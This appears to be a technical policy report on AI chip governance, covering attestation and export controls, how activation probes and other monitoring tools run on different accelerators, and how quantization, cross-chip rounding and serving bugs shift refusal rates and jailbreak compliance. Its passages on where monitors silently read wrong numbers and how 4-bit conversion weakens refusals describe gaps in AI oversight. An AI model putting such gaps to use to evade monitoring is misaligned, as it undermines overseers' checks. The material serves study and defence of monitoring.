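Rules on exports work best if someone can tell where a chip is and what it is doing after the sale. On-chip governance means building that ability into the chip and its firmware. Most proposals involve one of the following:

- **Attestation.** The maker puts a secret key in each chip that nobody can read out. The chip uses it to sign a statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, and anyone with the maker's public key can check the signature.
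- **Location checks.** A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 km. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that fast can't be in mainland China. An operator can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer.
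- **Usage reporting.** The chip counts operations or network traffic and signs the totals, so that an inspector can compare them with what the developer declared.

The other two depend on attestation. Without a key in the chip, a location check would only prove that some computer near Singapore had answered.

Every chip family needs its own version because only the maker can install the key and sign the firmware. Usage reporting depends even more on the chip's design. A GPU receives kernels from its host computer one at a time, while a TPU usually runs a large program that XLA has compiled in advance. A counter has to record which units did the work and in which format, and the units and formats differ between chips and generations. An inspector could therefore learn nothing about a TPU from a check that works on a Blackwell GPU, and a laboratory such as Anthropic, which uses chips from four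 suppliers, would need four trustworthy systems.

### What the chip families offer

Companies have so far built most of the necessary parts to sell confidential computing, which protects data and model weights while the chip is using them. Encryption normally protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data inside an isolated area that even the operator of the data centre can't read.

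Nvidia is furthest ahead, and its data-centre GPUs have supported confidential computing since the H100. Google Cloud rents out servers in which an AMD processor and Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs both run in protected mode. Data stays encrypted as it moves between them, and the hardware can sign a statement that both are protected. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing software that lets data-centre operators check where their GPUs are, but the software is optional and an operator who smuggled the chips would not install it.

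Google announced its version for TPUs on 9 November 2026. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes the TPU 8tx as a system for confidential inference with a secure enclave in the hardware, meant for governments and regulated companies that want to run advanced models on sensitive data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, it uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, but with an AMD host processor instead of Google's own Arm-based one and a Boardfly network instead of a torus. Google had given no specifications or delivery date by mid-November, and its product page lists the 8tx as "coming soon".

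The choice of an AMD host suggests that Google can reuse part of the system it already runs for Nvidia's GPUs. If so, both can share the same host attestation, and only the accelerator attestation has to be developed for each chip. The choice also shows that security depends on the whole server, since the same chip supports confidential computing in one system and, as far as Google advertises, not in the other.

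Less is publicly known about Amazon's and Huawei's chips. Amazon's Trainium servers use Nitro, its system for isolating customers from each other and from Amazon staff. Nitro can be used to verify what software a server has started, but this covers the host more than the accelerator. US law cannot make Huawei report to the US government, whatever security features its Ascend chips have.

Confidential computing can also make supervision harder. Governments want the protection it gives model weights against theft, but a cloud company that can't see into a customer's workload can't check whether the customer is training a model or what the model is doing. The company would still know who the customer is and how many chips it rents, which is enough for the remote-access rule. To learn more, a regulator would have to rely on attestation of the software or recompute some of a model's outputs, which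 is difficult if different chips give slightly different results.

The best-known bill on this subject is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025. It would require location checks on export-controlled chips and require exporters to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to remote access to rented chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. BIS has since restricted remote access through conditions on chip exports.

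Nvidia opposes mandatory controls inside its chips. It argues that attackers could exploit any built-in means of tracking or disabling a chip, and that customers will buy elsewhere if they suspect a chip has one. The security argument is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks, because a chip that only signs a reply to a timed message gives attackers little to exploit. The argument about customers has some support, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in the H20, though Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

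### In-house chips and a handful of suppliers

Co-design leads more companies to make chips for their own use, which seems to weaken controls that work through sales. If Google keeps its TPUs in its own data centres, regulators have no buyer to screen or invoice to inspect. This problem is smaller than it seems, for two reasons.

Export controls apply to shipments, even when there is no sale. Google would need a licence to send TPUs to its own data centre in a restricted country, just as Nvidia would for GPUs. In-house chips are also coming onto the market. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, writes that Google now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres and has nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier labs and trading firms. This gives regulators more sales to monitor, and it means chips can go missing from more places.

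The supply chain behind the chips is very narrow. TSMC makes the most advanced chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all high-bandwidth memory outside China. A laboratory that starts designing its own chip still depends on these suppliers. BIS already uses this dependence in a due-diligence rule issued in January 2025, which requires a manufacturer to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised company designed it or other evidence shows that it isn't. The rule addresses cases like that of Huawei, which obtained TSMC dies through another company. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule leaves designers without approved status fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are.

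Memory may be the better target for controls as models change. Decode, reinforcement learning and long texts all depend on memory bandwidth, and BIS has a separate category for high-bandwidth memory. Designers can get more arithmetic from the same silicon with narrower number formats or better circuits, but they have fewer ways to do without memory.

In-house chips make it harder for outsiders to check what a laboratory is training. When a laboratory rents Nvidia GPUs from a cloud company, the laboratory, the cloud company and the chip maker are separate, and each could confirm part of the account. Google designs the TPU, would hold its signing keys, runs the data centre and trains Gemini. Google would therefore be vouching for itself in a signed report of Gemini's training compute, unless an outside inspector examined the firmware and controlled some of the keys. Anthropic keeps more of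 this separation by using Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, but would lose some of it by designing its own chip.

Co-design probably has little effect on efforts to keep chips out of China, because the chips still depend on the same foundry and memory makers. But co-design makes domestic supervision of the largest laboratories harder, since fewer independent parties can confirm what they report.

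### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Supporters of the controls can point to shortages that Chinese companies themselves admit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Huawei says it can't make enough Ascend chips to meet demand, and DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4-Pro when production of the Ascend 950 grew. Huawei's customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes by September 2026. Together these match roughly 300,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, a fifth of the capacity of one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Introl's article also cites data suggesting that controls have widened the gap in computing power, but it gives few details that readers could check.

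Critics reply that the controls redirected Chinese developers instead of stopping them. DeepSeek developed FP8 training and compressed attention while its American rivals could buy more GPUs, and the controls gave Chinese laboratories a reason to move their software to Ascend. On this view, the United States delayed its competitors but lost sales and influence over Chinese software, and pushed those competitors to become more efficient.

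The evidence for redirection is weaker than it first appears. Most of DeepSeek's methods help on any accelerator, so it would have had some reason to develop them anyway. It also published them, so an American laboratory can use the same methods on many more chips, which leaves the ratio between the two sides' computing power unchanged.

DeepSeek's success with V3 is also poor evidence that the present controls fail. The H800 was legal to export until October 2023, so V3 mostly shows that the 2022 rule was badly designed, because developers could build a model around the chip's slower links. A shortage of memory or of chips overall is harder to work around. The effect of controls is also harder to judge because Chinese developers have never faced controls that closed off the H800, the H20 and rented data centres abroad all at once.

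Even effective controls would produce only a modest delay. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a fifth of its rival's computing power and equally good algorithms. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it trails by

log 5 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.6 years, or about seven months

and by about five months if growth is 50-fold. A Chinese model that matches an American one half a year later is therefore compatible with a severe shortage of chips, and doesn't show that the controls had no effect. The shortage should be more visible in things that depend on volume, such as the price of serving a model, the number of users and the number of experiments a laboratory can run. The case for a real slowdown looks stronger on those measures than on the quality of the best Chinese models.

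Large sales of the H200 would provide a better test. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and slightly more than Huawei's Ascend 910C, whose TPP works out at about 12,500. If Chinese laboratories start to release models faster and charge less for them after the H200s arrive, a lack of chips was holding them back.

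## Which interpretability and monitoring tools work on which chips?

Chip counts and licences show how much computing power a developer has, but not how its models behave. Researchers use interpretability tools to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, and monitoring tools to check a model while people are using it. Some of these tools work on any chip and others need new software for each type of chip, depending mainly on how much access they need to the model's internal numbers.

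| Access | What researchers do with it | What the chip's software has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Test behaviour, classify prompts and answers, read the model's written reasoning | Nothing beyond ordinary serving |
| Output probabilities | Measure how sure the model was of each token | The probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
| Activations | Detect or change what the model represents internally | A way to copy or alter numbers in the middle of the computation |
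| Gradients | Trace which inputs or activations led to an answer | A backward pass through the model |
| Weights | Compare two versions of a model, or edit one | A readable file, and kernels that accept edited weights |

Tools that need only text work with any chip. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, classifies prompts and answers as safe or harmful in the same way whichever chip generated the text. But it can only judge text that already exists. In *Undercurrent*, a paper on an open-source monitoring library from the company Wrynx, Khatri (2026) argues that a tool that reads activations can stop an answer before the first harmful token.

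Output probabilities are available on nearly any chip, because every serving program has to compute them to choose the next token. A weight file can be copied to any computer, so comparing two versions of a model doesn't depend on the chip either. Activations and gradients are harder to get, because they exist only while a chip is running the model. Gradients also need a backward pass, and OpenAI built its Jalapeño chip for inference only, so OpenAI probably computes them on other hardware.

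### Reading an activation in ordinary PyTorch

In eager mode, PyTorch's usual way of running operations one by one, reading an activation takes a few lines of code:

1. The researcher loads the model, which PyTorch represents as a sequence of layers, and picks one, often near the middle.
2. They attach a forward hook to that layer. A hook is a small function that PyTorch calls every time the layer finishes, and it receives the layer's output.
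3. They run the model on a prompt. When the chosen layer finishes, the hook receives a table with one row of numbers for each token.
4. The hook copies the row it needs, often the one for the last token, to the memory of the host computer.
5. After collecting rows from many prompts, the researcher trains a probe on them. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the row. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates the property that the researcher is looking for.

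Most probes read the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Khatri trained probes on 2,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones from the residual stream of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The work took about four minutes on a laptop. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, the probes scored the toxic one higher 82 to 85% of the time. When Khatri attached a probe to the running model, it stopped the response to an insult after one token. Khatri doesn't present the probe as a usable toxicity detector, but the experiment shows how little work a probe needs when the software supports it.

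### What fused code hides

On Nvidia's GPUs, vLLM can speed up serving by recording the sequence of kernel launches as a CUDA graph and replaying it without returning to Python. Hooks are Python functions, so they don't run during a replay. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) therefore tells vLLM users to switch off CUDA graphs first, which slows serving somewhat.

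vLLM also merges tokens from many users into one table, and the order of the rows changes at every step. A capture tool has to work out which row belongs to which request, or it could judge one user by another's text.

Fusion causes subtler errors. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer passes on two tables, its latest output and the residual stream before that output. The next layer's first kernel adds them. Khatri warns that a simple hook reads only the first table, which is not the residual stream, without raising an error. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification* does this with Llama 3.1 8B, so it would read the wrong numbers on the vLLM versions Khatri describes. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering models by changing their activations, edits the sum of the two tables instead. Khatri checks each release of Undercurrent by running the same small model in vLLM and in ordinary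 PyTorch and requiring the activations to agree within 0.1%. Reading the wrong table would fail this test, because the error would be about as large as the activations.

Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* points out that fused attention kernels don't write out their attention scores, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Capture tools can't read these scores unless someone replaces the kernel.

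XLA's fusion hides activations on TPUs in the same way. To read one, a developer has to declare it as an additional output and recompile the program. The compiler must then keep values it might otherwise have discarded, which may prevent a fusion that made the program faster.

According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI builds its software for Jalapeño around a single large kernel, the "gigakernel", which loops on the chip so that the host doesn't have to launch each piece of work. The host therefore has no natural point between layers to read anything, so an engineer would have to write the copying, or the probe itself, into the kernel.

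### What the open tools support

TransformerLens and nnsight are the main open tools for research, and both work through PyTorch. TransformerLens used to contain its own version of every model it supported. Version 3.0 instead adds hooks to the Hugging Face versions and covers 48 model architectures (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The new interface can't yet split a model across several chips, which rules out most frontier-sized models.

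Other tools work inside vLLM, which is faster. One is *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in in a UK government code repository. When its developers extracted one layer's activations from a model with 30 billion weights, it was 8 times as fast as plain hooks on a Hugging Face model and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, though about 20% slower than vLLM with no extraction. They tuned it on the cluster where they ran the comparison, and an unreleased version of nnsight matched its speed on one GPU. On 16 H100s, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, in under five minutes.

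vLLM now has its own extraction feature too. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it adds a dummy model whose fake attention layer stores the activations in a KV cache, and vLLM then saves that cache like any other. This reuses machinery that vLLM already has for multi-token prediction and similar methods. But it saves activations only for the prompt, so it can't follow what happens while the model writes its answer.

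The table shows how these tools might work on each chip. The entries for the last three chips are mostly inferred from how the software works, because the reported tests of vLLM-Lens and Undercurrent ran on Nvidia GPUs, except for Undercurrent's speed tests, which ran on a laptop's CPU.

| Chip | Hooks in ordinary PyTorch | Capture inside a serving program |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Yes | Yes, with vLLM-Lens, nnsight, Undercurrent or vLLM's own feature |
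| Google TPU | Should work in eager mode, through TorchTPU | vLLM has a TPU plug-in, but the capture tools would need testing and probably changes |
| Amazon Trainium | Should work in eager mode, through TorchNeuron | Would need testing and probably changes |
| Huawei Ascend | Should work through Huawei's PyTorch adapter | Would need testing and probably changes |

Porting the tools inside vLLM is harder than porting the hooks. Khatri's library depends on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it works with only one minor version of vLLM and has passed its tests with only one GPU process. In July 2026, SGLang ran on TPUs through JAX, which doesn't have PyTorch hooks, and LMSYS (2026) announced plans for a PyTorch version.

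### What eager mode on TPUs changes

Before 2026, researchers had poor options for stepping through a PyTorch model on a TPU. Google's older software had an experimental eager mode that ran a small language model at about 45% of compiled speed and an image model at about 1%, according to its documentation page, *eager mode*. The page recommends using the mode only for debugging and side tasks.

TorchTPU prioritizes eager mode. Simpson reports that it runs the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face without special preparation. Basile and colleagues describe three eager modes. Debug Eager waits for the host after every operation, which is slow but useful for finding errors. Strict Eager runs one operation at a time without waiting, much as PyTorch does on a GPU, so a hook should find a layer's output in the usual place. Fused Eager groups operations and is faster, but a hook that copies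 an activation to the host would presumably end a group early and lose some of the speed.

TorchTPU therefore gives researchers with TPU time a plausible way to use TransformerLens or their own hooks. It doesn't help with products, because a company serving millions of users will compile the whole model, and XLA will hide the activations again.

Amazon's TorchNeuron offers something similar on Trainium2 and Trainium3. PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's libraries now treat Trainium as an ordinary device. But in compiled mode, every new input length requires recompilation, so users have to pad their texts to fixed lengths. On Ascend, hooks probably slow models down more than on a GPU, because reading activations between small operations would undo some of the fusion that the Shenzhen team needed to raise utilisation.

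### The cost of looking inside

A monitor can save a model's activations for later study or examine them on the chip as they appear. Suppose a model has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, as Llama 3 70B does. Saving the residual stream after every layer takes

8,192 × 2 bytes × 80 ≈ 1.3 MB per token

and at 10,000 tokens a second that is 13 GB/s, or about 1.1 petabytes a day. For comparison, the KV cache of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 4.9 KB per token, so the activations would be about 270 times as large as the memory that V4-Pro needs to keep working. Saving fewer layers or tokens helps in proportion. Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of an 8,000-token text in a smaller model, for which four layers take 268 MB.

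A linear probe on one layer of Llama 3 70B takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions per token. One probe on each of the 80 layers takes 1.3 million operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for the model. The probes add about 0.001% to the computation, and a thousand probes on every layer would add about 1%. If the chip returns just the 80 scores, at two bytes each, instead of the activations, the traffic falls from 13 GB/s to 1.6 MB/s.

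A probe's arithmetic therefore takes little compute when it runs on the chip next to the activations. Undercurrent instead copies the activations to the host and runs its probes there. Khatri found that eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time GPT-2 took to produce one on a laptop. Jalapeño's fastest output for one user is 1,459 tokens a second, or 0.69 milliseconds per token. If each token had to wait for the same probes to finish, the wait would be nearly twice as long as the time needed to generate the token. A monitor can avoid this delay by running in the background, but then it raises the alarm later. Even a blocking probe in vLLM can stop a request only after at least one more token, because vLLM schedules the next step before it checks for cancellations.

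Larger tools need a lot of computation even on the chip. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An autoencoder with 65,536 features needs 8,192 × 65,536, or about 540 million, multiplications per token at each layer. Running one on every layer would take 43 billion multiplications per token, about 60% as many as the model itself uses.

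### When the model changes shape

Several changes to model design, some made to save hardware time, break assumptions in interpretability methods. DeepSeek-V4 has most of these changes. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes how SGLang serves the model but doesn't test interpretability tools on it, so most of the problems below are inferred from the model's design, not from experiments.

Nearly all probes are built for a single residual stream, meaning one list of numbers per token at each layer, but V4 has four in parallel. Reading all four quadruples the data, to about 3.5 MB per token over V4-Pro's 61 layers. Steering the model by adding numbers to one stream will have different effects on different inputs, because the way the streams mix depends on the input.

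Each column of the mixing matrix adds up to 1, so mixing doesn't change the sum of the four lists. Only the output of each layer changes it, so a researcher could treat the sum as an ordinary residual stream. But the model can also store information in the differences between the lists, which the sum would miss. Training the same probe on the sum and on all four lists would show how much information is lost.

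Researchers often study which earlier tokens a model attends to. V4 compresses attention, so each attention score refers to a merged entry that covers either four or 128 tokens, and the groups of four also share some context with their neighbours. Researchers therefore can't tell from a score which individual token mattered, and they can't change what the cache stores for one token without affecting others.

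A related problem occurs in any model when a provider reuses the KV cache of a long session. The activations for the earlier text aren't recomputed, so a probe can't read them. vLLM's extraction feature deals with this by storing the activations in the same paged memory system as the cache.

**Expert routing.** An expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes only about one token in 32, so studying it takes about 32 times as much text as studying a layer that processes every token. Experts in V4 are also harder to study because its fused expert kernel hides each expert's output.

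Tools that read the residual stream avoid this problem because it contains the experts' combined output. *VERS* edits the residual stream in mixture-of-experts models. The lie-detection probes in vLLM-Lens ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, which combine experts with sparse attention, but the published results give running times, not accuracy.

**FP4 weights.** Researchers sometimes remove a behaviour by making many small changes to the weights. FP4 values between 0 and 2 are 0.5 apart, in units of their block's shared scale, so rounding can erase any change smaller than 0.25. Storing the edited weights in FP8 avoids the loss but doubles their size, and the fused expert kernel accepts only FP4 weights in its own layout. TransformerLens 3.0 doesn't yet officially support models with weights compressed this way.

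### Evidence that chips are not the obstacle

Google DeepMind has used TPUs, the chips with the most aggressive compiler, for some of the largest interpretability projects. Its Gemma Scope (2024) contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models. The team trained them on TPUs and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which the 13 GB/s stream in the earlier calculation would take 20 days to produce. The team had a large budget and colleagues who build the compiler, but anyone can use the autoencoders on other chips because it released them as ordinary weight files.

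Companies also run probes in their products. Google uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini, which it runs on TPUs. Its researchers found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, so getting the probe to generalise was harder than getting it to run on the chip. Anthropic has described a jailbreak filter that uses probes on Claude's activations to decide which conversations need a closer check. Claude runs on four families of chip, so a filter like this needs a working version on each.

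AI systems can do more and more of the porting. Larson is building a tool in which Claude drafts the code that connects a new model to TransformerLens. vLLM-Lens's developers found that coding agents could add hooks fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals. OpenAI's Codex already writes kernels for Jalapeño, and making a kernel also apply a probe is a small addition. The main danger is a port that reads the wrong numbers without raising an error. Khatri's test, which compares the activations with those from ordinary PyTorch, is an easy way to catch this for any model small enough to run both ways.

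### Who is at a disadvantage

Frontier laboratories are probably the least affected, because they write the kernels and can add outputs to them. But their safety teams depend on the engineers who maintain the serving software. If those engineers remove an output to speed up a kernel, they can disable a probe, so a laboratory needs to treat its probes as part of the product and test them with every release.

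Outside researchers have good tools for studying open models on Nvidia's GPUs. Those without their own hardware can use NDIF, a service that runs experiments on large open models remotely and gives access to activations and gradients. University groups whose free computing time is on TPUs or Trainium have a harder task, though TorchTPU and TorchNeuron should make it easier. For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, the chip hardly matters to outsiders because they see only the text unless the company shares more.

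Companies that serve open models on chips other than Nvidia's are the worst placed to monitor activations. They have the weights, but they usually have no team to write kernels, and the open monitoring tools weren't built for their hardware. They will probably rely on text classifiers for now.

Government evaluators working inside a laboratory would need its engineers to write the code that captures activations from a fused kernel. The evaluators could check that code by asking for the same model to be run in ordinary PyTorch on a sample of prompts and comparing the activations. For a model with trillions of weights, this check would take many accelerators and the laboratory's cooperation.

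## Do safety results carry over when a model moves to another chip?

Developers test a model's safety before release and then serve it for months on whatever chips they have. Claude runs on hardware from four suppliers, and anyone can download an open model and convert it for a laptop. Each move changes the model's arithmetic slightly, which alters the wording of many answers but rarely changes how often the model refuses harmful requests. The main exceptions come from faulty serving software and from converting a finished model to 4-bit precision.

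### Why the same weights give different answers

Chips round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose two chips keep only three significant digits, and a model is about to answer a harmful request. It will begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that", or with "Sure", whichever scores higher. "Sure" scores 12.4. The score for "I" is the sum of 12.3 and four contributions of 0.04, which is 12.46 without rounding.

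- Chip A starts with the largest number. 12.3 + 0.04 = 12.34, which rounds to 12.3. The same thing happens three more times, so the total is 12.3.
- Chip B adds the small numbers first. They come to 0.16, and 12.3 + 0.16 = 12.46, which rounds to 12.5.

If the same model begins its answer with "Sure" on chip A and "I" on chip B, the two answers soon have little in common, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

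Real chips keep their running totals more precisely, but they add thousands of numbers, and each chip's kernels add them in a different order. Nvidia's tensor cores also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with identical software, always choosing the top-scoring token. The models' text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. With FP32 arithmetic, it differed on at most 0.51%.

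Most tokens are safe because the best one is far ahead of the runner-up. But for about 1% of tokens the gap in score is under 0.1, which makes the top token only about 10% likelier than the next. In bfloat16, changing the GPU typically moved the gap by 0.063. For small gaps, the share of tokens with a gap below x is roughly 0.1x, and only half of the shifts go in the direction that closes the gap:

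chance of a flip per token ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.3%

In a 1,000-token answer, the chance of at least one flip is about 96%. In FP32, where the typical shift is 0.000018, the same calculation gives about 0.1%.

Even a single chip gives varying answers to the same prompt, because the number of requests it processes together changes how its kernels divide the work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent Qwen3-235B one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's conclusion that TPUs and CPUs have the same problem. Mixture-of-experts models can add to the variation, since which expert processes a token may depend on other users' tokens.

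Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of additions and avoid the tensor cores. These kernels produced bit-identical results on all three GPUs, but avoiding the tensor cores makes them slow, so the method suits audits better than everyday service. Some apparent hardware differences have other causes. Llama 3.2's prompt template, for example, inserts the current date, which alone changed up to 37.6% of the answers when a test ran over two calendar days.

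### Different words, similar rates

Changes in a model's answers matter for safety only if they lean in one direction. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested this by converting three models with 3 to 4 billion weights from bfloat16 to 8 bits, a bigger disturbance than a change of GPU. Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and forced it to begin with the first words of a compliant reply. Only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit answers matched the originals word for word, and in two of the models about 10% changed between harmful and harmless.

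The overall rates barely moved. Kaya measured shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, which are within the range expected from chance. If 56 of 562 answers change and each is equally likely to change either way, the net difference would typically be about √56 ≈ 7.5 answers, or 1.3 points.

Most services pick tokens partly at random, so users already get different answers to the same question. An attacker who wants a rare harmful answer can ask again, and gains little by switching to another chip. Differences between chips do matter when an investigator wants to replay an incident exactly, or when engineers set a monitor's alarm threshold using activations from one chip and then run the monitor on another.

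### Anthropic's three faults

Faulty software is different because its errors can all be biased in the same direction. In a postmortem on 17 September 2025, Anthropic described three faults in its serving systems that had overlapped for several weeks in August and September.

The largest bug had little to do with chips. From 5 August, some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8%, went to servers meant for a coming version that accepts a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong servers, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

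The other two faults occurred on TPUs. On 25 August a wrong setting caused the servers to give high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in top-k, the step that narrows the choice to the most likely tokens. Anthropic used a fast, approximate version. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but the XLA compiler moved some steps to FP32, and the mismatch sometimes caused the most likely token to be dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in 2024. Removing the workaround in late August exposed a deeper compiler bug that returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Claude Haiku 3.5 was affected for almost two weeks, and Anthropic's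 notice to users, *Model output quality* (2025), also lists Opus 3 as affected. The routing fault is the only one for which Anthropic reported the share of requests affected.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so benchmark scores barely changed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and users on different platforms reported different symptoms. Anthropic corrected the routing, undid the TPU setting and switched to exact top-k in FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also added a check for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

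The postmortem is about quality, but the top-k fault could also affect safety. The first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, so a server that drops the most likely opening may replace a refusal with something else. Testing before release can't catch this kind of fault if it is introduced afterwards.

More faults of this kind may appear as AI writes kernels for more chips. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) rechecked 2,638 AI-written kernels that had already passed acceptance tests. Where the checks applied, 23.6% gave wrong values on new inputs and 18.1% broke on data of a new shape. Tests that accept any result within a tolerance can also miss serious errors. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) put five kinds of fault into the last stage of a kernel, and its test suite never detected four of them, even when the fault corrupted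 every output number.

### Does lower precision weaken refusals?

Quantization converts a finished model to a narrower number format by rounding every weight. Kaya also tested 4-bit versions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) covers eight models with under 2 billion weights. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares 51 combinations of model and format, and *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) covers harmful medical requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives refusal rates for a much larger model in three formats.

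| Source | Model and format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Three models, 8-bit | No significant shift |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | Harmful answers after a forced compliant opening rose from 18.0% to 24.2% |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | Compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight models, 4-bit | Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points |
| Kadadekar | Six models, 4-bit (AWQ and GPTQ methods) | In 7 of 11 versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held up |
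| *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | Refusals fell from 37.3% to 30.7% |
| Reflection | Beam, 501 billion weights | Refusals: 88.9% in bfloat16, 89.7% in FP8, 88.5% in Nvidia's NVFP4 |

Experiments on small models explain why published results conflict. Kaya replaced the rounding errors in the 4-bit versions with random errors of the same size, and the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real errors moved the estimates the other way. The shift therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 21 percentage points lower than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy had a jailbreak compliance rate 5 percentage points lower. The two studies also used different prompts and software.

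Ordinary quality checks don't reveal these shifts. Kadadekar's worst case, a copy of Llama-3.2-1B quantized with GPTQ, scored higher on a measure of text quality even though its refusal rate fell by 68 points. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before but complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often. Huawei checked that DeepSeek-R1 kept its accuracy in INT8, but that doesn't show whether its refusals changed.

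Poor measurement can also exaggerate the effect. Abbas and colleagues measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals with a keyword search, but harmful compliance, corrected against human labels, rose by only 2.6 points. Rearranging the batch also changed the answers from their 8-bit method, affecting 57% to 119% as many answers as converting the model to 8-bit did.

Training in the low-precision format should avoid much of the problem. DeepSeek post-trained V4 with FP4 expert weights, so a safety test in FP4 covers the rounded weights that users get. Moving those weights to a chip that computes in FP8 adds no rounding error, but converting them to INT8 would.

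There is little direct evidence for this benefit. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested a weaker version of the idea, briefly fine-tuning finished models with 4-bit weights. Even with harmless training examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 0.3% to 16.9%. The paper still rates this as safer than plain conversion, but it tested the converted models under harsher sampling settings. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes the opposite. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even at full precision, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the format. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares ways of pre-training in 4 bits but leaves post-training to future work. A useful experiment would post-train two copies of one model, one in FP4 and one in 16 bits, and give both the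 same safety tests.

### Checking which model produced an answer

A customer or regulator may want to confirm that a provider is running the model that passed the tests. Signed reports from the chip (attestation) can identify the software, but a server with a compiler bug would pass that check. Inference verification looks at the output instead. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues:

1. The provider writes an answer, choosing tokens with random numbers from a seed that the checker also knows.
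2. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is cheaper than writing the answer.
3. At each position, the checker combines its own scores with the same random numbers and finds the token it would have chosen. If that differs from the provider's token, it records how far apart their scores are.
4. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs.

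When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match. When the provider and checker used similar systems, the method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

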